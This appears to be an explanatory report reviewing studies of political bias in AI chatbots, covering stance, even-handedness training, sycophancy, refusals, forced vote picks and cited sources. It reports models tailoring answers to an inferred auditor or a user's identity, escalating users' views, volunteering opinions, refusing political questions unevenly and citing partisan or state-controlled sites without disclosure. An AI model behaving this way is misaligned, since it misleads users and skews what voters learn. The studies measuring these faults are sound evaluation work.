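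For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), researchers took every issue from three popular Swedish voting guides, websites that match users with parties by comparing their answers. This meant the choice of issues did not depend on the researchers' own sense of what was controversial. The issues included whether to introduce an aviation tax and whether to recognise a third legal gender. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral towards the proposal, then compared the results with the positions of the eight parliamentary parties, which the guides also record.

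No party consistently benefited, and the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok was the exception and deviated clearly on migration, crime and gender. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, says Grok's texts reflect more of Elon Musk's political views. The models largely complied when asked to argue for or against a proposal.

A model that sided with the left on taxes and the right on crime could average out near the centre without being neutral on either issue. The study classified each text's stance but not its arguments, so a "neutral" text might still give one side more space. The study's main strength is its breadth, since its 77 kinds of task are much closer to the range of real use than a single 30-word format.

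### Why the same model can pass one test and fail another

GPT-5.5 shows how far results can differ for one model:

| Test of GPT-5.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's mirrored requests, run by Phan and colleagues | 90% even-handed |
| Open questions in 30 words, from Schaul | 80% with left-leaning arguments only |
| Open questions without instructions or fringe topics, from the rerun | 16% with left-leaning arguments only |
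| The same answers, rescored for preference | 73% with at least a slight left lean |

The first reason is that the tests set different tasks. As with voter ID, a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still lean one way when an open question lets it choose what to emphasize. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest example because the same version was tested both ways. It scored 94% on Anthropic's paired prompts but gave extra emphasis to libertarian and left-wing arguments in the salience study.

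Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Removing the Post's instructions cut GPT-5.5's share of one-sided answers from 80% to 34%, a bigger change than the original gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found that system prompts can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. Results from a model tested without a system prompt may therefore not match what users see in the app.

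The studies also tested different versions of the models. The salience study used GPT-4o, from 2024, while the Post tested GPT-5.5. The salience study also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and older model than the Gemini 3.1 Pro that did so well in the Post's test. Comparing "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" across these studies therefore mixes differences between tests with differences between models.

The tests also use different reference points for the centre. The Post used the American left and right, the salience study used a list of arguments with nearly equal numbers on each side, and the Swedish study used eight parties. An answer in favour of public health care might look left-leaning in the United States but unremarkable in Sweden. The type of question can also affect where a model appears to stand. *Invisible coalition partner* (Barmettler, 2026) found that 66 models came out centre-left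 on abstract political questionnaires, but centrist and inclined towards the status quo when asked to vote on real Swiss referendums.

Some figures are not comparable. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, whose categories of bias include asymmetric coverage, estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes and computer code. If one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, almost a tenth of the political answers could be biased and the overall rate would still be just under 0.01%.

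### Training models to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues tried to train the asymmetry out of a model. In one of their examples of it, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticise Christianity and listed ten kinds of harm, including abuse cover-ups and colonialism. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and instead criticised particular laws, movements and interpretations. Either answer might be defensible alone, but the model applied different rules to the two religions.

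Their test consists of 50 pairs of topics with similar roles on opposite sides of US politics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. A model writes both for and against each topic. A judge then produces two scores:

- **Sentiment consistency** measures how similar the rhetoric is across a pair. The judge looks for techniques such as adding caveats for only one side or demanding more proof from it.
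- **Helpfulness consistency** is the average helpfulness of the individual answers.

A model needs to do well on both scores, because either one is easy to achieve alone. A model that hedges on everything is consistent but useless, while one that adopts whatever stance the user requests is helpful but may use harsher rhetoric against one side. The second score's name is misleading because, if the judge's three grades are evenly spaced, a model that fully helped the left and refused the right would get 50%, the same as a model that was half-helpful to everyone.

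The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward. For each topic used to train the model to use consistent rhetoric, the researchers generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. A judge placed the model's answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between them, and answers at the midpoint earned the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a second one for helpfulness, so a broken or useless answer earned nothing even if it was neutral. On a separate set of prompts, answers earned rewards for helpfulness alone. The whole process needed only about 1,000 prompts.

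| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |

The training substantially reduced the asymmetry but did not eliminate it. The small trained model beat every frontier model in the comparison on all three measures. Among the frontier models, Grok 4.1 Fast did best on the first two, with 47.4% and 87.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers during training and GPT-5.5 judged the final test, so the improvement does not come only from fitting the training judge's preferences. The result on Anthropic's pairs is the most convincing, because those prompts differ considerably from the training prompts.

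Phan and colleagues report that training preserved the model's overall helpfulness, and its helpfulness score almost doubled. When they gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness instead of training them, sentiment consistency rose but helpfulness fell by about as much, so the average did not change.

This training could make a model fairer between users while giving each of them a more one-sided answer. The rewards penalise hedging, and a model loses marks on the test for presenting both sides without a resolution. That makes sense when a user requests an argument for one side, but when someone asks an open question about abortion, balance may require presenting both sides without a verdict.

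The method also depends on its examples. If the generated left-leaning texts are milder than the right-leaning ones, the midpoint between them is not neutral, but the model learns to treat it as balanced. The researchers checked for this when choosing a model to write the examples, but they have not tried examples written and labelled by people. Mirrored topics can also differ in merit. Obama and Reagan had different records, so accurate criticism of one may be harsher than accurate criticism of the other.

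## Taking a side, agreeing with the user and refusing to answer

A chatbot could set out the cases for and against Norvale's rent cap in equal detail and then add, "I think the cap was a mistake." This kind of bias lies in the stance the model takes towards the question and the user, so it can occur even when the arguments are balanced. OpenAI defines four forms of it. An opponent of the cap might ask, "Why has this idiotic rent cap wrecked our city?"

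- **Personal political expression** means presenting a political opinion as the model's own: "I would scrap the cap."
- **User escalation** means adopting the user's stance and amplifying it: "It's a disaster, and the council should be ashamed."
- **User invalidation** means dismissing the user's view, beyond disagreeing about facts: "People who say the city is 'wrecked' just want higher rents."
- **Political refusal** means declining a political question without a good reason: "I can't discuss housing policy."

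The question is a loaded prompt because it assumes the cap has wrecked the city. A reply that calmly lists the ways the cap has done so is still sycophantic, because it accepts the premise even without escalating it. Pointing out that evictions fell corrects the premise without belittling the person, so it is not invalidation. Developers have to watch for both faults, since a model trained to stop flattering users might start lecturing them.

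### OpenAI's test of ChatGPT

OpenAI's evaluation, published in October 2025, added a fifth category, asymmetric coverage, which is a lack of balance between the sides' arguments. The test has about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. The versions range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. For the US border, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

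A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI also wrote reference answers as examples of objectivity and used them to check the judge. Even these did not score zero, so a score slightly above zero is not necessarily a fault.

The worst bias scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, while charged prompts produced moderate bias. Charged liberal prompts had the strongest effect. The most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation, while refusals and invalidation were rare. The pattern of faults was similar across the models.

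OpenAI's overall score cannot show whether ChatGPT leans left or right, because escalating a liberal's anger and escalating a conservative's both raise it. OpenAI also graded its own models with its own judge and did not report how often that judge agreed with people. It left out answers that use web search, which matter most for news.

OpenAI's estimate for real traffic is under 0.01% of all answers, which it attributes partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the US midterms, refers to the 2025 evaluation but gives no new scores.

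### Why one prompt is not enough

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which describes a different test from the Chinese NewsBench, shows why researchers need to vary the wording. Forum AI gave four chatbots two opposite claims, "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy":

| Chatbot | "Protect democracy" | "Threaten democracy" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Agreed | Agreed |
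| Grok | Agreed | Disagreed |
| Claude and Gemini | Engaged without taking a side | Engaged without taking a side |

ChatGPT and Grok would have looked equally right-leaning on the first prompt alone, while on the second alone ChatGPT would have looked the same as a chatbot that always opposes voter ID laws.

Averaging the two answers doesn't solve the problem. Score an answer +1 if it favours the laws, −1 if it opposes them and 0 if it does neither. Let a be the score on the "protect" prompt and b the score on the "threaten" prompt. Two separate numbers then describe the chatbot:

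fixed lean = (a + b) ÷ 2

following the user = (a − b) ÷ 2

Grok has a fixed lean of 1 and a following score of 0, and ChatGPT has the reverse. Claude and Gemini score 0 on both measures, as would a chatbot that refused both prompts. A study that reported only the average would rate ChatGPT and Claude as equally neutral, even though both ChatGPT users would have received one-sided answers.

A single pair cannot show how a chatbot usually behaves. Forum AI's full test covered 12,542 answers to 3,136 prompts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that almost a quarter of the answers failed the neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times, while Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left.

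These ratios compare one type of failure with another, so they don't show how often a chatbot fails. They also depend on the mix of prompts. If a chatbot adopts its users' political lean, its failures will lean left more often when more of the test prompts have left-leaning wording, even if the chatbot has no fixed lean.

In some failures, the model gave an opinion that nobody had requested. Asked about political corruption, ChatGPT first wrote that it would not call anyone legally corrupt without a conviction, then offered a "shortlist" with Donald Trump as "the clearest top case". Grok called the premise of a question about wealth and fairness "mostly a stereotype driven by envy".

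### How firmly models hold a position

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 24 issues, most of them outside US politics, such as the war in Ukraine and the Kashmir dispute. They asked each question directly in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Then they changed the prompt in four ways and checked whether the stance changed. One of these was to translate it, and the other three were:

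| Change to the prompt | Stances that changed, out of 216 |
|---|---|
| Adding an argument against the model's stance | 45 (21%) |
| Adding an argument for each side | 37 (17%) |
| Reversing the question, such as "justified" to "unjustified" | 27 (13%) |

In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (55%), the model kept its stance through every change tested. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues, while Mistral-7B, a small older model, changed its stance on 19. GPT-5 first answered that demands for democracy were the main driver of the Arab Spring, but answered that they were not after the researchers added a brief counterargument.

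A new argument can justify a change of position, but the arguments in this study were only about a sentence long and made familiar points, so they probably added little that was not already in the models' training data. Changing position when the question is merely reversed is harder to defend, because the facts and arguments are the same. GPT-4o and DeepSeek never did this, while Grok-3-mini, the most consistent model overall, did so on four issues.

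Part of the instability may be random. The researchers used a setting that makes answers more varied, and they did not repeat the direct questions to see how often a stance changes by chance. Paraphrasing alone produced at least one contrary answer from Mistral on 11 issues. The number of tests also varied by model and issue, because two models could not answer the translated prompts and some issues had no relevant second language. The figure of 118 is therefore specific to this set of prompts.

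A steady stance can also be biased. DeepSeek called allegations of human rights violations in Xinjiang unfounded and politically motivated, and kept this position when the prompt included a counterargument. But every model said that women should have the same rights as men, and few people would want a chatbot to change its answer on that.

Alali and colleagues conclude that models almost always take a side. Many of their prompts encouraged this by ending with just two options, such as "[Russia, Ukraine]". The study is therefore better evidence of which side a model picks when prompted to choose than of how often it gives an opinion unasked.

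### Whether models answer to please the auditor

A model's stance may also depend on who seems to have written the prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that standard tests of slant partly measure how much a model tailors its answers to the researcher it infers is asking.

Researchers gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three sets of multiple-choice questions about politics. The largest set came from Pew surveys, which also show how Democrats and Republicans answered. The researchers measured how close a model was to each party with the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to make the model's answers match the party's, multiplied by how far it moves along the answer scale.

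Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Among Democrats, 60% choose the first option, 20% the second, 10% the third and 10% the fourth. Republicans show the reverse pattern. If a model picks "strongly agree", its average distance from Democrats is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.7 steps. Dividing by the maximum of 3 steps gives 0.23. The same calculation gives 0.77 for Republicans, so the answer counts as closer to Democrats.

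The researchers then asked the 500 most partisan questions again, adding one sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." For the 30 most partisan, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Stated asker | Questions answered more like Democrats (range of six models) | Model says the asker wants the Democratic answer (average) |
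|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

A conservative asker reversed the result for every model, while a progressive asker changed it much less. Answers moved eight times as far to the right for the conservative as they moved to the left for the progressive. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the unnamed asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. Telling the models that the asker was an academic auditor changed the results by at most five percentage points. The researchers infer that when no asker is named, the models already answer as if to a left-leaning auditor.

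The eightfold difference is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a model that starts on the left has little room to move further left, whatever it assumes about the asker. In the four-option example, a model that already picks "strongly agree" cannot get any closer to Democrats, but switching to "strongly disagree" would cut its distance from Republicans from 0.77 to 0.23. If a model's share of Democratic answers goes from 75% to 88% for a progressive and to 30% for a conservative, it has moved 52% of the possible distance in the first case and 60% in the second.

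Törnberg and Schimmel found that the models leaning furthest left by default also moved furthest right when a conservative was asking, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as a sign that the models were adapting to the asker. But a model that starts further left has to shift more to reach the same conservative answers. The correlation is also based on only six models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98.

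Another possibility is that the models treated "As a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but reply that the models predicted that a Democratic answer would be welcome even when the prompt gave no identity. However, a model that tends to give an answer might also predict that other people want it, and the researchers asked for the prediction and the model's own answer in the same response.

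The most informative check used askers with no stated politics, and the left lean seems to persist for them. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models' answers moved 0.47 away from Democrats on the distance scale when the asker was a conservative Republican, but only 0.035 for an "ordinary American", 0.032 for a retiree and hardly at all for a student doing homework. If the models leaned left mainly to please an academic, the lean should have shrunk considerably for the last three askers too.

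The paper's evidence supports only the conclusion that a slant score measured without stating who is asking doesn't describe the answers a declared conservative will get. The paper does not claim that the lean is an artefact. The limitation on slant scores affects multiple-choice tests most, because their format suggests that a researcher is asking. Tests that use ordinary open questions, such as the survey in which Americans judged chatbots' answers, give the model fewer such clues.

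Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that a progressive asker has a weak effect and OpenAI's finding that charged liberal prompts cause the most bias could both be correct, because they use different measures. OpenAI measured distance from objectivity, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured movement from the default. If the default is left of centre, a small push to the left takes the answer further from neutral, while a push to the right first brings it closer.

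### Reacting to an identity or an opinion

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separately tested how 13 models respond when a user reveals an identity ("I'm a conservative") and when a user reveals an opinion ("this regulation will ruin local businesses"). They used 450 short invented news items that contained evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air quality standards led to 22% more investment projects in renewable energy but raised manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%.

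Each model wrote a comment of up to 200 words on the item alone, with a description of the user, with a first-person opinion, or with both. Three judge models scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The researchers then calculated how far apart right-wing and left-wing versions of the same cue pushed a model:

| Model | Effect of identity | Effect of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
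| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative figure means that Kimi moved away from the opinion the user expressed. A test that used only stated opinions would miss Kimi's strong reaction to identity. Across all 13 models, those that reacted most to identity tended to react least to opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi's comment moved 6.9 points to the right, in line with the stereotype rather than the stated opinion.

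Sycophancy also affected which facts and arguments appeared. The judges found that 9% of comments omitted one side's facts or arguments when the model knew nothing about the user. This rose to 20% when the user gave an identity, 28% when they gave an opinion and 39% when they gave both. Across the same conditions, the share of comments that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 30%, 38% and 49%. Users who have given only an identity may be least likely to notice the bias, because they never stated a view for the answer to repeat.

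The set-up probably exaggerates the effect of identity. The user descriptions included a political profile as well as a label, and the model was instructed to give an opinion for that user, which encourages it to tailor its answer. The size of the shifts is also uncertain, because the judges' scores correlated only 0.63 with people's scores on a sample of 100 comments.

But each test was a single exchange, and real users can keep pressing. Vetto, a company that runs its own benchmark, had a model play a persistent user in 54 political conversations. The most common failure was drifting towards the user's position under sustained pressure.

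### Refusals and forced choices

Researchers can reduce refusals by forbidding evasive answers, but this changes the behaviour they are measuring. In October 2026 the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 US midterm races, three times per race. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), the prompt added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." The counts below come from 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"):

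| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |

Headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) leave out the refusals. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of the answers that named a major-party candidate, but in 66% of all its answers. GPT chose the Democrat in 97% and 75%, respectively. The two models still differ greatly, and matching local voters doesn't explain the difference. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

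The refusals depended heavily on the set-up. When Convovo switched off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT did so in 43. Convovo made both changes together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. Convovo reached the models through the interface for software developers, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. Not all consumer products refuse, though. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were recommending candidates before the midterms.

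A model that declines to tell anyone how to vote treats both parties alike. Refusals are politically biased when a model rejects one side's requests more often than the other's, and a total refusal rate doesn't show whether this happens. In Anthropic's test of paired prompts, Claude models refused 3% to 5% of requests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. The test has 2,700 prompts, so a 5% rate means 135 refusals, which could be split 68 to 67 between the two sides or 110 to 25.

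The best evidence comes from pairs in which the model refuses only one prompt. Let L be the number of pairs in which it refuses only the left-leaning request, and R the number in which it refuses only the right-leaning one. If refusals are equally likely on either side, then

z = (L − R) ÷ √(L + R)

should usually fall between −2 and 2. With L = 28 and R = 22, z is 0.8, which could easily be chance. With L = 10 and R = 40, it is −4.2, which is strong evidence that the model refuses right-leaning requests more often. Pairs in which it refuses both prompts don't affect the result.

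This count also has to include polite evasions, like the ones Anthropic's two judges disagreed about. A search for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss them.

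## Which sources the answers rely on

Source selection bias is a systematic tilt in which outlets and documents an answer draws on or cites. It can arise at four stages:

- **What the model searches for.** Different search terms lead to different pages.
- **What the search engine finds.** It can return only pages in its index, ranked by its own rules.
- **What the model reads.** It may open three results out of twenty, and a paywall may keep it out of a fourth.
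- **What the model cites.** It may use a page without linking to it, or link to a page that doesn't support the claim.

Readers see only the citations, and most studies count only those. A tilt in the citations could therefore come from any of the four stages.

### From search terms to citations in the 2026 Senate races

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, followed five models through these stages before the US midterms. Every day from 17 October to 3 November, they asked each model the same open question about each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five from each model per race per day.

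The models differed in their search terms. Claude looked up polls for 30% of its answers and the candidates' positions for 6%. GPT and Gemini mostly looked up positions and rarely looked up polls. Grok looked up the candidates, the issues and how to vote.

When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually had less than 10% of their sources in common. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind of site. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also relied on Wikipedia and polls. The most cited news outlet was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

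These differences affect what a voter learns, but they are not evidence of a partisan slant, because two models can cite different pages that report the same facts. Campaign sites are a good source for what a candidate promises, but they leave out what the campaign would rather not discuss. An answer that relies on them is balanced only if it uses both candidates' sites.

Search engines also differ in the sources they return. In *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, Poudel and Weninger (2025) searched for 57 contentious topics in the news sections of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in autumn 2024, running each search alone, with "Biden" added and with "Trump" added. Google returned the most politically neutral sources, while Bing and DuckDuckGo were more likely to return right-leaning ones. Adding "Trump" shifted the results towards left-leaning outlets on all three engines.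 One extra word in a chatbot's search terms could therefore change the slant of its sources, although chatbots don't necessarily use the same indexes as these news pages.

### How researchers classify the links

To measure source selection across thousands of answers, researchers extract every link, identify the website and look it up in a list of ratings. Identifying the publisher can be hard. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of how models answer questions about Iran in Persian, collected 1,152 answers in one day. Google's models gave links that hid the publisher behind a temporary address, so the collection script had to follow each link before it expired. BBC Persian shares a domain with the rest of the BBC, so identifying it required the full address. Yahoo republishes stories from many outlets, so a link to Yahoo doesn't show which outlet wrote the story.

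Some lists infer a news outlet's political leaning from the politics of the people who share its articles, while others, such as AllSides, rely on people's judgements of its content. Separate lists rate outlets' reliability.

The last step is to compare the result with a baseline, such as the links that a search engine gives for the same questions:

net lean = share of right-leaning sources − share of left-leaning sources

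added lean = net lean of the chatbot − net lean of the baseline

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's news sources lean left and 2% lean right, so its net lean is −18 points. If a search engine's net lean is also −18, the chatbot adds no lean beyond the search engine's, but its readers still get ten left-leaning sources for every right-leaning one.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in AI search

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed about 24,000 conversations from March to May 2025. They came from Search Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two AI search models and choose the better answer. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of which were to news outlets.

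Yang measured outlets' political leaning with scores based on more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to voter registration records. A score of −1 means mainly Democrats shared an outlet's links, and +1 means mainly Republicans did. Yang classified outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and outlets above 0.33 as right-leaning. The last column of the table covers only outlets with a quality rating.

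| Models from | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning | High-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

(The paper's text gives the centre shares for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but Google's shares would then add up to 102.3%.)

Right-leaning outlets are rare among the cited sources, but which company's models slant most depends on the measure. OpenAI's models had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning sources, at about 48 to 1, compared with about 33 to 1 for Google's and 20 to 1 for Perplexity's. They also had the smallest net lean (the right-leaning share minus the left-leaning share), at −14 points, compared with −26 for Google's and −22 for Perplexity's. Net lean is the better summary here because dividing by a right-leaning share close to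 zero makes the ratio very high.

Yang expected political questions to attract more partisan sources, but found no significant link between questions about the news and the leaning of the sources. Yang infers from this that the pattern comes mainly from the systems, not the questions. The data are only a weak test of that, because most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment. It is hard to predict from the study how the same models would choose sources for a question about abortion.

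In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, users' preferences were not significantly associated with the political leaning or quality of the outlets cited. A company that tunes its chatbot to win such comparisons would have little incentive to change its sources.

### How the ratings and the baseline change the verdict

Yang's left-leaning category includes foreign outlets such as Sina, a Chinese web portal; RBC, a Russian business news site; and the newspapers *El País*, *Le Monde* and *The Hindu*. The scores reflect which Americans share an outlet's links, so a foreign outlet can count as left-leaning because its American readers are mostly Democrats. Left-leaning outlets among Google's 20 most cited made up 5.6% of its news citations, and foreign outlets accounted for 4.6 of those percentage points. The equivalent figures are 3.9 of 6.1 points for OpenAI and 2.8 of 3.6 for Perplexity.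 Some of the apparent liberal slant may therefore come from citing foreign outlets.

Other labels err in the opposite direction. Yang's scores put the *New York Times*, CNN, the BBC and *The Guardian* in the centre. AllSides' *Google News Bias Analysis, 2025* (2025) also rates the BBC as centre, but rates the *New York Times* and CNN as "Lean Left". Relabelling only those two as left-leaning would raise Perplexity's left-leaning share by about 3 points. *The Wall Street Journal*, whose opinion pages are conservative, also counts as centre in Yang's data, so citing it doesn't raise the right-leaning share.

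When a model relies on few outlets, how a single outlet is classified can greatly change the measured political lean of the model's citations. Reuters made up 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations and AP 12.2%. A list that classified AP as left-leaning would raise the left-leaning share of those citations from 14.5% to about 27%.

The choice of baseline can reverse the direction in which a model appears to lean. Compared with an equal split between left and right, all three companies' models lean left. Yang also describes an experiment in which Jaidka and Furniturewala put more than 80,000 queries from 11 countries to Google News and to an AI search tool built on GPT-4o. The AI tool's sources were slightly less left-leaning than Google's, so compared with Google News, the tool leans slightly right. Poudel and Weninger found that Bing's news results were more right-leaning than Google's, so the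 same tool might appear to lean left if Bing were the baseline.

Comparing a chatbot's sources with a search engine's shows whether the chatbot increases or reduces the existing tilt, which is useful to its developers. Comparing them with an equal split between left and right measures the tilt in what readers receive, but nobody has shown that an equal split would make an answer fairer. If one side's outlets published twice as many articles about Norvale as the other's, an equal split would give each of their articles half the chance of being cited that the other side's articles have.

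### Quality, access and publisher deals

The most obvious explanation for the shortage of right-leaning sources is quality. If chatbots prefer outlets with a reputation for accuracy, and fewer right-leaning outlets have one, chatbots will cite fewer right-leaning outlets even if politics plays no part in the choice. Yang found that roughly nine in ten rated citations or more went to high-quality outlets, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Yang did not compare left- and right-leaning outlets of the same quality. The quality scores also draw on ratings from organisations such as NewsGuard, a company that grades news sites, and some conservatives consider those ratings biased. If they are right, adjusting for quality could hide a political slant in the chatbots' choice of sources.

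Chatbots may also rely on worse pages because better sites block them. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research showing that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, more often than misinformation sites do. In their own audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and a detection program classified about 16% of the pages the chatbots cited as AI-generated. Blocking can explain a shortage of right-leaning outlets only if those outlets block crawlers more often than left-leaning ones.

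Deals between publishers and AI companies appear to strongly influence which mainstream outlets a chatbot cites. In Yang's data, at least eight of the ten outlets that OpenAI's models cited most, including AP, the *Financial Times*, Axios and *Time*, belonged to publishers that had announced agreements with OpenAI. Those eight made up 37% of the OpenAI models' news citations. Most were much less prominent in citations from the other companies' models.

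IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) found a similar pattern in Britain when it tested how often four AI tools used different outlets for 100 news queries. IPPR is a think tank that wants AI companies to pay for news. ChatGPT used *The Guardian*, which has a deal with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers, and never used the BBC, which has tried to block AI companies. It used the *Telegraph* in 4%, GB News in 3% and the *Daily Mail* in none. Contracts and blocking may explain some of the strong left tilt that a count by political leaning would show.

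*The Guardian* was also Gemini's most common source, at 53%, so the deal with OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation. Two products from the same company can also differ in how often they use an outlet. Google's Gemini never used the BBC, while Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5% of the queries that produced an overview.

Deals with publishers probably explain which outlets a chatbot favours better than they explain its political lean. In Yang's data, all three companies' models leaned left even though they cited largely different outlets. The lean seems more likely to come from a shared cause, such as how search engines rank pages or the supply of highly rated news.

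### Partisan sites styled as local news

The Alaska Independent looks like a local newspaper but comes from the political publisher American Independent Media. Its rival, The Alaska Navigator, belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. Researchers call such sites "pink slime". They are a particular problem for chatbots because their names make them look like independent sources in citations.

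In a September 2026 audit, NewsGuard asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that 12 of these sites, six on each side, had recently covered. According to the results quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one of the sites, and 7.7% cited no other source in their text. Only one of the 81 told the reader that the site was partisan.

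| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Each percentage is based on only 24 answers. The difference between ChatGPT's 17 and Grok's 7 is too large to put down to chance, but chance could explain the difference between ChatGPT's 17 and Claude's 12.

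The 48.2% figure also doesn't apply to election questions in general, because the analysts chose subjects that the sites had written about. That is a sensible way to test whether chatbots filter out such sites, but a voter who asks about a well-covered race would probably see these sites less often.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts note that the left-leaning sites published far more often, which may explain the gap better than any bias in the chatbots. A researcher could separate the two explanations by matching each left-leaning article with a right-leaning one of similar length, date and subject, and comparing how often the chatbots cite each.

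NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). The extension looks more useful when chatbots cite bad sources more often. This is a reason to look closely at the choice of questions, but it doesn't change what the chatbots cited.

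A separate test found the same fault in ChatGPT, which cited partisan sites posing as local news. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), a report for NPR, the US public radio network, describes ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a close House race. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first and linked to the Beacon. ChatGPT cited sites from this group in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out who runs the sites. Huo also found that Google's products avoided promoting them, so a chatbot that searches the web can avoid relying on such sites.

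### State-controlled media

Forum AI tested more than 12,500 answers and found that about 15% cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. For answers on foreign policy, the share was 35% overall, 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. Russian outlets and Chinese ones such as Xinhua and Global Times appeared often, and Iranian outlets appeared less often.

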